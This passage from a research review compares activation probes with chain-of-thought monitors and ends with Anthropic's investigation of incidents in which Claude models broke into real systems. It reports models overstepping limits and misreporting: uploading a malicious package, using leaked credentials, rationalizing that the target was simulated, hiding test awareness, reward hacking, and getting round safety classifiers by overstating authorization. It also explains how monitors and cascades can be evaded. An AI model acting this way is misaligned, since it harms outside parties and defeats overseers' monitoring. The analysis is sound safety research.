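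The graphs also describe the substitute better than they describe the model. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can show what information attention moved but not why. The Dallas experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the graph that led to it, because it changed the real model's answer.

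### When the answer is already there

Researchers can ask a narrower question about many more examples: at what point in the reasoning could someone have predicted the answer? Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points and predicted the model's eventual choice among four options in three ways:

- An attention probe used the activations up to the cutoff.
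- Forced answering prompted the model to choose immediately, without the rest of its reasoning.
- A CoT monitor read the text and named the option the model had settled on, or answered "N/A" if it hadn't settled on one.

The study compared the methods on MMLU, an easier benchmark whose questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder one with graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

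The researchers summarized this by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved. If the probe's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% over a chain of thought while the monitor's rose from 25% to 90%, the gains would be 0.10 and 0.65, a difference of 0.55. A difference near zero means the answer became available in the activations and the text at about the same rate. The table gives their figures, which average the differences over short stretches of reasoning.

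| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the difference nearly vanishes for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS, so the text can lag behind the activations even on a hard benchmark.

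Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% before the first reasoning step. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

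Some of the gap between the probe and the monitor has an innocent explanation. The monitor had to wait for the model to settle on an answer in writing, and people who already know their conclusion also often give the argument first. The extra text can also be a real check on the answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the model corrected its reasoning to account for the question being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. An auditor who ignored the text after the probe became confident would have missed this correction.

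On average, though, the later text made little difference to accuracy on easy questions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy but saved fewer tokens (50%).

Model size affected the results much as difficulty did. The researchers ran the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar across the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the full 671-billion-parameter model's answers were the most predictable from the start. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so a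 benchmark that once required such reasoning may stop requiring it as models improve.

The researchers also asked whether changes of mind in the text were genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. This difference suggests that such moments often reflect real uncertainty, but it is too small to support the paper's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts substantially. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider on MMLU after the probe's prediction shifted, while GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before a shift, and this pattern changed with the analysis settings.

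The probe may read information the model doesn't use. Forced answering guards against this because the model itself has to produce the answer. It also needs no access to activations, and it led to much the same conclusion. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined probes with activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction to see whether the output follows, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They concluded that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often determine their answer before they start writing.

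### Swapping features in small models

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used patching to study what a chain-of-thought prompt changes inside a model. They gave grade-school math problems to two small, old models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. One prompt began with three examples solved step by step, and the other contained only the problem.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations after the second layer, at the last token of each prompt, into features. They copied the strengths of some features from the run with examples into the run without examples, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

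In the larger model, the swap consistently raised the log-probability of the correct answer. With the larger of two feature dictionaries, swapping just two features raised it by more than 3.2, making the correct answer about 25 times as likely (e³·² ≈ 25). In the smaller model, the effects varied widely, and the swap often lowered the log-probability. Inserting features in the opposite direction had little effect on the larger model in the main comparison.

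Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but the experiment compares prompts before the model has written any steps of its own, so it can't show whether those steps would have produced the answer. Solved examples also teach a model what kind of answer to give. If they lead it to predict a number, it will give the correct number a higher probability even if it hasn't solved the problem.

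Another result makes the swapped features hard to interpret. In the larger model, features chosen at random often helped more than those that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But the random features were meant as a control, and because they often did better than the selected ones, it is hard to credit any particular feature with carrying a step of reasoning. The descriptions of the features don't help much either. They were scored by how well they predicted when a feature would be active, and the average correlation in the larger model was only 0.056 with the solved examples and −0.013 without them.

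The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that solved examples change the activations of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in ways that affect its answer. It covers only two models, and its authors warn that the result may not hold for larger ones.

### What a check can certify

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should state whether they tested the link from the model's computation to the written reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, or from both to a monitor's verdict.

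Researchers who confuse these links can end up working on the wrong problem. In the security study, the jury of language models agreed only slightly with an independent expert who saw the same material (κ of about 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two human graders agreed moderately (κ of 0.56). The jury's weakness was therefore at least partly a lack of skill, and training the model to write more faithful reasoning might not have fixed it. A developer whose monitor works well may also wrongly conclude that the reasoning explains the model's behavior and stop investigating.

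Li and colleagues propose that every claim come with a "licensing statement". It names the property in question and the record examined, then marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed. In their example, a university wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor but worries that it defers to false claims from experts. Their results would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims in similar cases. The university could only provisionally assume that an answer was based on the written reasoning, until someone tests that link by editing or cutting the text. It shouldn't present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer, because the tests didn't support that.

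Li and colleagues argue that this caution would still apply to better monitors, because a better monitor could also succeed by looking only at the answer, as a simple rule did in their study. And if a monitor becomes better than people at judging code, agreement with people can no longer prove it right, so researchers would need other evidence, such as running a reported exploit to see if it works.

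Activations can currently support two fairly specific claims about written reasoning. Researchers can use a well-calibrated probe to show that the answer to a multiple-choice question was already predictable at a given point in the reasoning, even in a model with 671 billion parameters. They can sometimes use patching or circuit tracing to show whether a particular intermediate result contributed to a particular answer. Neither claim shows that a whole chain of thought is faithful, and the later steps may be unfaithful even when no early answer is found.

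The evidence also comes from tasks with short, known answers. An agent that works for hours has no set of four options for a probe to distinguish between, and its plan may change many times. Outside researchers can run these checks on their own only on models with open weights, which is why DeepSeek and GPT-OSS appear so often in this work. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, researchers need the developer to run the checks or grant access.

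## Do the two monitors miss the same cases?

Faithfulness checks test one answer at a time. A developer with millions of transcripts to watch could instead run an activation monitor alongside a CoT monitor and hope that each catches what the other misses. This helps less the more often both monitors miss the same case.

### How overlap limits the gain

The argument for using both monitors has four steps:

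1. A CoT monitor misses misbehavior that the model doesn't write about or describes in innocent terms.
2. An activation monitor misses misbehavior that doesn't resemble its training examples.
3. These weaknesses have different causes, so the monitors should often miss different cases.
4. A developer who investigates every alarm from either monitor will therefore catch more than one who uses a single monitor.

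Most of the doubt concerns the third step. Activations can contain information that the text lacks, such as Opus 4.6's unwritten suspicions that it was being tested. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that could tell correct chains of thought from incorrect ones, even though the stated confidence was almost the same for both (4.87 and 4.55 out of 5). But a developer can't infer from such examples how often a second monitor would catch something the first missed.

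Suppose the CoT monitor misses a share m₁ of the bad transcripts and the activation monitor misses a share m₂. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where φ (phi) is the correlation between the misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the monitors tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

If the CoT monitor misses 20% of bad transcripts and the activation monitor misses 30%, the first term is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The square root is about 0.18, so a φ of 0.5 adds 9 percentage points, and both monitors miss about 15% of bad transcripts. The CoT monitor alone catches 80 of every 100, and the table shows how many more the activation monitor catches.

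| φ | Both miss, per 100 bad transcripts | Extra transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.76 | 20 | 0 |

Some overlap is likely even if the monitors work in unrelated ways, because subtle cases are harder for both. Suppose half of the bad transcripts are blatant and half are subtle. The CoT monitor misses 5% of the blatant ones and 35% of the subtle ones, and the activation monitor misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are then 20% and 30%. If the misses are independent within each half, 0.5% of the blatant cases and 17.5% of the subtle ones get past both monitors. Overall, both monitors miss 9% of the bad transcripts, compared with 6% if their misses were independent across all of them.

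The second monitor also adds false alarms. Among a million transcripts with 100 bad ones, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags about 10,000 harmless transcripts. If either of two such monitors can raise an alarm, the total can reach about 20,000. If the two monitors' misses are independent, the developer would review roughly 700 extra false alarms for each extra bad transcript caught. If the misses are correlated at φ = 0.5, the figure is about 2,000.

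A developer willing to review 20,000 false alarms could instead lower the threshold of a single monitor until it flags 2% of harmless transcripts. Using both monitors is worthwhile only if together they catch more cases than the better one would alone at that threshold.

### Which monitor catches more

Most studies compare the two kinds of monitor but don't measure what they catch together. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) comes closest to addressing overlap. It covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and reports that probes caught cases that CoT monitors had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

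The company studied three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. It found a direction in the activations by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, the researchers looked at the internet text that activated it most. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use.

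If the probes caught hacks that the CoT monitors missed, the two didn't miss exactly the same hacks. Calculating φ would also require knowing how many hacks only the CoT monitors caught and how many neither caught.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. When misbehavior is this common, most of a monitor's alarms can be correct even if it flags 10% of harmless runs. The same false alarm rate would make most alarms wrong if misbehavior were rare.

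Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes for statements a model knows are false on long agent tasks from two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs the researchers also told it to complete a hidden one. After each step, they used the same yes-or-no question method as in their other tests. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor reached 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

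The differences were larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, which cost far more to run. The researchers chose each detector's threshold on the test data, so all of these detection rates may be somewhat too high.

The text monitors in this comparison saw the agent's actions but not its chain of thought or system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this design because they expect future models' reasoning to become less useful to monitors. Their result shows that probes can beat action-only monitors, but it doesn't show how probes compare with monitors that also read the reasoning.

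The researchers knew which runs included a hidden task because they had assigned it. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided which steps served that task, so the labels for individual steps depend on a language model's reading of the transcript. The deception team at FAR.AI, the research organization behind the study, had already argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026) that methods using a model's internal representations were more promising than monitoring text.

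In *Did you lie?*, a study from UK AISI, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave the text monitor the chain of thought and found the opposite ranking. They trained 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret and deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65.

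The same three detectors had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when the researchers told the underlying models to lie. The detectors may have learned signs of following an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model has been trained to lie. The comparison also favors the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to verify that each organism held its secret belief. An organism that kept the belief out of its reasoning would have failed this check.

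Hollinsworth and colleagues later applied their own probes to seven of these organisms and got better results on most of them. But they kept only the lies that a CoT monitor had flagged, so the test included none that the monitor had missed. It therefore shows that a probe can detect a lie without access to the written reasoning, but not whether the probe would catch lies that a reader of the reasoning misses.

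Text monitors also did well in a lie-detection competition. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that a small judge model went "much further than we expected", partly because it could use its own knowledge and the context of the conversation. Probes worked fairly well in single scenarios but were much less dependable outside their training data.

### When the reader is the weak point

A text monitor can also fail to use evidence in the text it reads. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to test this. In one, the monitor is given an unfinished chain of thought from Qwen3-32B and has to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers ran the model 50 times from the same point and used the example only if at least 45 runs agreed. The labels come from the model's behavior, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

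On this task, probes trained on other kinds of problem had AUROCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2, prompted as a monitor, did worse than chance. In at least 93% of cases, it predicted that the model was about to stop, when the true share was half.

Methods other than language-model monitors did best on six of the nine tasks. But these methods included a simple classifier that counts words in the chain of thought, and on average it also beat the GPT-5.2 monitors. The classifier had no access to activations, so at least some of the evidence the language models missed was in the text. The classifier and the probes were trained on labeled examples, while the GPT-5.2 monitors were given at most a handful.

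Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which a language model falls short, to build a testbed for better methods. Six wins out of nine is therefore weak evidence of how often probes would beat text monitors in ordinary use. On one of the tasks, spotting reasoning that leads to an unusual answer, most methods of either kind did little better than guessing, so neither monitor helps much with such cases.

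### Counting the shared misses

Direct counts of overlap are rare. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) provides one, although neither detector read the activations of the model under observation. The study used 720 replies from three language models, half of them in response to prompts that encouraged flattery, emotional dependence or invented memories. One detector was a frontier language model that judged the replies. The other was a classifier that used the internal representations of a separate, very small model reading the same replies.

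An automatic judge had labeled 225 replies as showing the unwanted behavior. Shin's figures imply the following counts for those replies:

| | Small model caught it | Small model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge caught it | 114 | 47 |
| Judge missed it | 37 | 27 |

The two detectors missed the same 12% of bad replies, compared with the 9.4% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) is about 0.12. Shin reports 0.097 for all errors, including false alarms. Flagging a reply when either detector flagged it raised the true positive rate from 71.6% to 88.0%.

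The false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 25.3% because the small model flagged about a quarter of the harmless replies. With 100 bad transcripts in a million, the same rates would catch about 16 more bad transcripts and add about 250,000 false alarms, so the low overlap doesn't make up for the second monitor's imprecision.

Shin could count the 27 shared misses only because the replies had labels. Without labels, a developer sees only three of the four cells and has to estimate how many cases both monitors missed. A developer who assumes the monitors miss cases independently would estimate 37 × 47 / 114, or about 15, which is too low by almost half.

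Shin notes that the judge's advantage may partly reflect agreement between two frontier models, since an automatic judge had set the labels too. The choice of label also changed which detector did better. When the detectors had to find replies that showed the behavior, the judge's AUROC was 0.811 and the small model's was 0.690. When they had to find replies whose prompt had encouraged the behavior, whether or not it appeared, the small model led by 0.804 to 0.718. But the two were about equal on this second task when the judge could give a graded score instead of only a yes or no.

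A second monitor can add little even when φ is low. For example, a program that flags 1% of transcripts at random has misses that are independent of the first monitor's, but if the first monitor misses 20% of cases, adding the program lowers the miss rate only to 19.8%.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found a similar problem among 24 language models that looked for planted flaws in code. Skilled monitors tended to agree because they found the same flaws, while weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. Earlier, *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* had found that diverse groups drawn from 12 monitors did better than individual monitors. In Jha's larger pool, the gain over a group's best member shrank as the group's average skill rose, and choosing groups for low agreement did no better than using the single best monitor.

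All of Jha's monitors read text, so a good probe might still add more to a good text monitor than another language model would. But the result suggests that disagreement between a probe and a CoT monitor is only weak evidence that they have complementary strengths until someone checks which one was right.

### One score from two monitors

Developers can combine the two monitors' scores into one and investigate the transcripts that rank highest. The standard method uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a given pair of scores is among bad transcripts than among harmless ones.

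Suppose a transcript's probe score is 20 times as common among bad transcripts as among good ones, and its CoT monitor score is 30 times as common. If the two scores are independent within each group, the pair is 600 times as common among bad transcripts. If 100 in a million transcripts are bad, the chance that this one is bad is about 6%, compared with 0.2% from the probe score alone and 0.3% from the CoT monitor score alone. If both monitors respond to the same superficial cue, multiplying the ratios counts that evidence twice, and the true chance is lower.

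Hua and colleagues (2025) showed in *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* that two monitors together can be better than either alone. They used likelihood ratios to divide a fixed budget between running monitors and acting on their results, with an algorithm that tries every order in which a developer could call the monitors. In an example from *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors*, a post about the same work, the more expensive text monitor runs only when the probe's score is in a middle range. In a code review test, the method's true positive rate was more than double that of a naive baseline.

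*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured combined scores on several tasks. The table shows the share of bad cases caught with thresholds set to keep the false positive rate below 5%.

| Task | Text | Activations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing high-stakes requests | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Predicting refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Predicting that an agent will obey planted instructions | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

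Combining the scores helped substantially on the first task. On the second, the combined monitor did no better than the activation monitor alone. On the third, the text and activation monitors each caught two of 38 bad cases and the combined monitor caught one, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The labels for the third task came from the benchmark's own check of whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction.

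None of the text monitors read a chain of thought. They used word patterns in the input and, for two of the tasks, also predictions from a language model with 14 billion parameters. The gain on the first task is therefore over a fairly weak text monitor.

Gao also points out that an ideal reader of the text would gain nothing from activations, since it could recompute them. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) instead treats activations as a separate channel, so the possible gain in accuracy depends on what they reveal about the behavior beyond the text. The second description fits better in practice, because a CoT monitor is usually a different model that can't reproduce the monitored model's computation. The activations can therefore contain evidence that the monitor can't infer.

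False alarms add up across checks as well as across monitors. If a monitor has a false positive rate p at each of n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, ten checks give a 40% chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured their 1% rate per step, so an honest agent that took 50 steps could have up to about a 40% chance of triggering an alarm. The real chance is probably lower, because errors within one run tend to occur together.

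A monitor's actual false-alarm rate may differ from the rate its threshold was meant to achieve. On the planted-instruction task, thresholds that Gao had set for at most 10% false alarms produced rates of 18.7% with activations and 20.0% with text or the combined score. To be 95% confident that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and at least 299 for a rate of at most 1%. Another of Gao's tests, with a web-browsing agent, had only 23 such cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

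### What researchers expect from each record

Some interpretability researchers think a model can be monitored reliably only through its internal states. A model could reach a harmful decision before it writes anything, or while it writes about something else, and someone reading the text could not then find the decision.

This argument is sound about where evidence can be. The identical denials in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues are an example, at least with the chain of thought removed. But evidence in the activations is useful only if a monitor can find it, and the activation probes that Cooney and colleagues tested scored at most 0.65 on lies that a reader of the reasoning could usually detect. People who hold this view can accept that today's tools are inadequate, but then their argument supports research on better activation monitors more than it supports relying on current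 ones.

In *Could mech interp ever be as good as chain of thought?*, MacDermott doubts that interpretability will ever do better than readable reasoning. MacDermott imagines that after ten years of great progress, researchers can roughly explain any output and make good guesses about an AI's hidden reasons, and suggests that chain of thought already offers much the same. If that isn't safe enough, interpretability would have to explain at least 99% of an outcome to be an improvement.

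In Cooney and colleagues' results, the judge that read the chain of thought did best, which fits this skepticism. But it scored 0.82, far from 99%, even on a test that favored it. Ivanova and colleagues' prediction task had the opposite result, although the chain of thought was fully readable. The comparison may also change over time. Someone replying to MacDermott expects reinforcement learning to make chains of thought less faithful without damaging interpretability as much, and Astra's reasoning has already been less informative to monitors than its predecessor's.

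Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and co-wrote the nine-task study, expects neither record to be fully reliable. In an interview Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he called it "so convenient" that models reason in readable English, but also "very fragile". He no longer expects interpretability to give a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, but would consider a moderately reliable detector of deception very useful. He favors the "Swiss cheese" approach to preventing accidents, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some of what the others miss.

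Of the three positions, Nanda's fits the measurements best, but the measurements also show its limits. Combining two monitors catches more cases only if they miss different ones, which is what φ measures. Shin's φ of 0.12 is encouraging but comes from a different kind of detector, and Gao's combined scores clearly helped on only one of the three tasks in the table.

The order of the layers matters too. To save money, a developer might run a probe on every transcript and have a CoT monitor read only the ones the probe flags. If the CoT monitor can dismiss the probe's alarms, a bad transcript gets through unless both monitors catch it. With miss rates of 20% and 30% and independent misses, this arrangement misses 44% of bad transcripts, more than either monitor alone. But if false alarms are also independent, it cuts them from about 20,000 per million transcripts to about 100.

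## How developers use both in monitoring and investigations

Because a probe takes little compute, developers have good reason to run it before a language model monitor. But it is hard to combine the two this way without missing every case that either one misses.

### Screening with probes

Kramár and colleagues reduced this loss by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Their cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it if it scores above the upper one. A language model reads only the prompts in between and decides whether to flag them.

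Suppose a developer handles a million prompts a day, and a language model can check each one for a cent. Checking them all costs $10,000. A probe that costs a ten-thousandth as much scores them all for $1. If 8% of the prompts have probe scores between the thresholds and go to the language model, that adds $800, for a total of $801. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. A cascade of the two could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, or $200 a day in this example.

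A cascade can catch more attacks than the language model alone because the probe flags some that the language model would have missed. Suppose that of 100 attacks, 60 score above the upper threshold, 35 score between the two thresholds and 5 score below the lower one. A language model that catches 80% of each group would catch 80 attacks by itself. In the cascade, the probe flags the top 60 and the language model checks only the middle 35, catching 28 of them, for a total of 88. The gain is smaller if the middle group is also harder for the language model. The lower threshold is a weak point, because an attacker whose prompt scores below it never has to fool the language model.

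The figures for the cascade come from tests, not from the probes Google uses in Gemini. Anthropic tested a similar design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), using a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. At that setting, the probe was almost as robust to jailbreaks as separate classifier models, and combining it with such a classifier improved robustness and reduced the compute needed. The probe learned from scores that a fine-tuned version of Claude gave to the training conversations, so it may have picked up some of that model's mistakes. This would make the two stages more likely to miss the same attacks.

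Both projects aim to stop people from misusing a model. To find misbehavior by the model itself, developers still rely mostly on language models that read transcripts, and they use activations mainly to investigate particular cases.

### Investigating the Claude incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must hack a practice target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

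To look for further cases, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Like a cascade, it ran a filter that needs little compute before a more compute-intensive review, but the filter worked on text rather than activations.

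In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

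The change was partly due to a test that used only text. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model could evidently recognize such signs in isolation. In its reasoning during the incident, however, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had interpreted 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real.

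The researchers then looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down, using NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens, or T-lens. To build a T-lens for the word "probably", researchers average the activations that come just before that word in a large body of text. They then measure how closely a new activation resembles this average.

The T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real. At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA description was of a real Stripe checkout page that had loaded.

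Anthropic considers this only weak evidence that the model had unwritten doubts. The difference in the T-lens results is small, and NLA descriptions often contain false details. A description of a "real" checkout page might also just mean that the page worked. Running the same analysis on exercises that really were simulated would show how often such descriptions appear anyway.

The NLAs also produced descriptions of the model rationalizing its behavior. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had said, under later questioning, that its actions were harmless. In some descriptions, the model was building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the descriptions may just reflect that text.

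Editing the transcript gave clearer evidence about what influenced the model. The researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, then let the model continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. The written belief could therefore change a lot without affecting the action, so the chain of thought is a poor explanation of why the model went ahead. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

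### Where the two records agreed

In another incident, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost access to its assigned target. It used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into an outside company's system. It stopped when it eventually recognized a real company.

For this model, the activations mostly gave no reason to doubt its reasoning text. The researchers found no sign that the model was hiding uncertainty or secretly believed the internet was real. At one point in the transcript, however, the model had established that its internet access was real, and NLA descriptions showed it constructing reasons to continue.

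Anthropic also asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs showed a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the remaining 15 answers, it is weak, because a sign that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

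The reasoning text was more informative about Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the site and its users were real, but it assumed that the exercise gave it permission. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior. A banner denying permission cut the share of runs in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The researchers could find the mistaken assumption by reading the text and confirm its importance by changing the prompt.

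Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about the interpretability and transcript-editing results. That experience is a practical reason to start with the text, but the July account shows the danger of relying on the text alone.

### When reasoning misleads the monitor

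Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents. The offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the fact, and a second stage filters the alarms. The "auto mode" classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, checks each proposed action before it runs. The cyber classifiers block hacking in released models. The table shows the share of actions or turns each one flagged.

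| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with reasoning | about 1% | only after the model wrote about the harm | about 50% |
| Offline, without reasoning | about 50% | none | – |
| Auto mode | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |

Mythos 5's chain of thought led the offline monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Removing the reasoning raised the share of actions it flagged to about half. But the same monitor caught the internal model only because that model identified the harm and wrote about it. Developers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

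Anthropic refers to "probe classifier scores" for the cyber classifiers, so activations seem to have contributed to their results. But these scores don't show that a probe would catch a disobedient model. The classifiers detect hacking, which was the assigned task, and the exercise's instructions alone triggered them. Anthropic therefore leaves them off during cyber evaluations.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for models that try to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic says it reliably catches the behavior in the incidents, but the company designed it with those cases in mind, so they are not an independent test. Anthropic has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Through such monitoring, it caught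 rare instances of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorized.

Anthropic uses internal evidence more regularly in its tests before release, and the Opus 4.6 audit was an early example. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in writing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored how strongly the internal evidence linked test awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that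 Anthropic doesn't estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell how much to discount good results in the audit.

### What developers plan to add

Lindsey (December 3, 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work and toward research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. This research includes finding misalignment that a model doesn't verbalize and tracing the causes of bad behavior.

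Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring, which reads activations directly, has become more urgent. Lindsey cites Astra's reduced monitorability and the fact that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That ability makes it riskier to lack good activation monitors, but it doesn't make the monitors any more accurate.

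Anthropic has monitored activations at scale during training, at least for research. The table of contents of its Mythos Preview system card lists a section on doing this with reinforcement learning transcripts.

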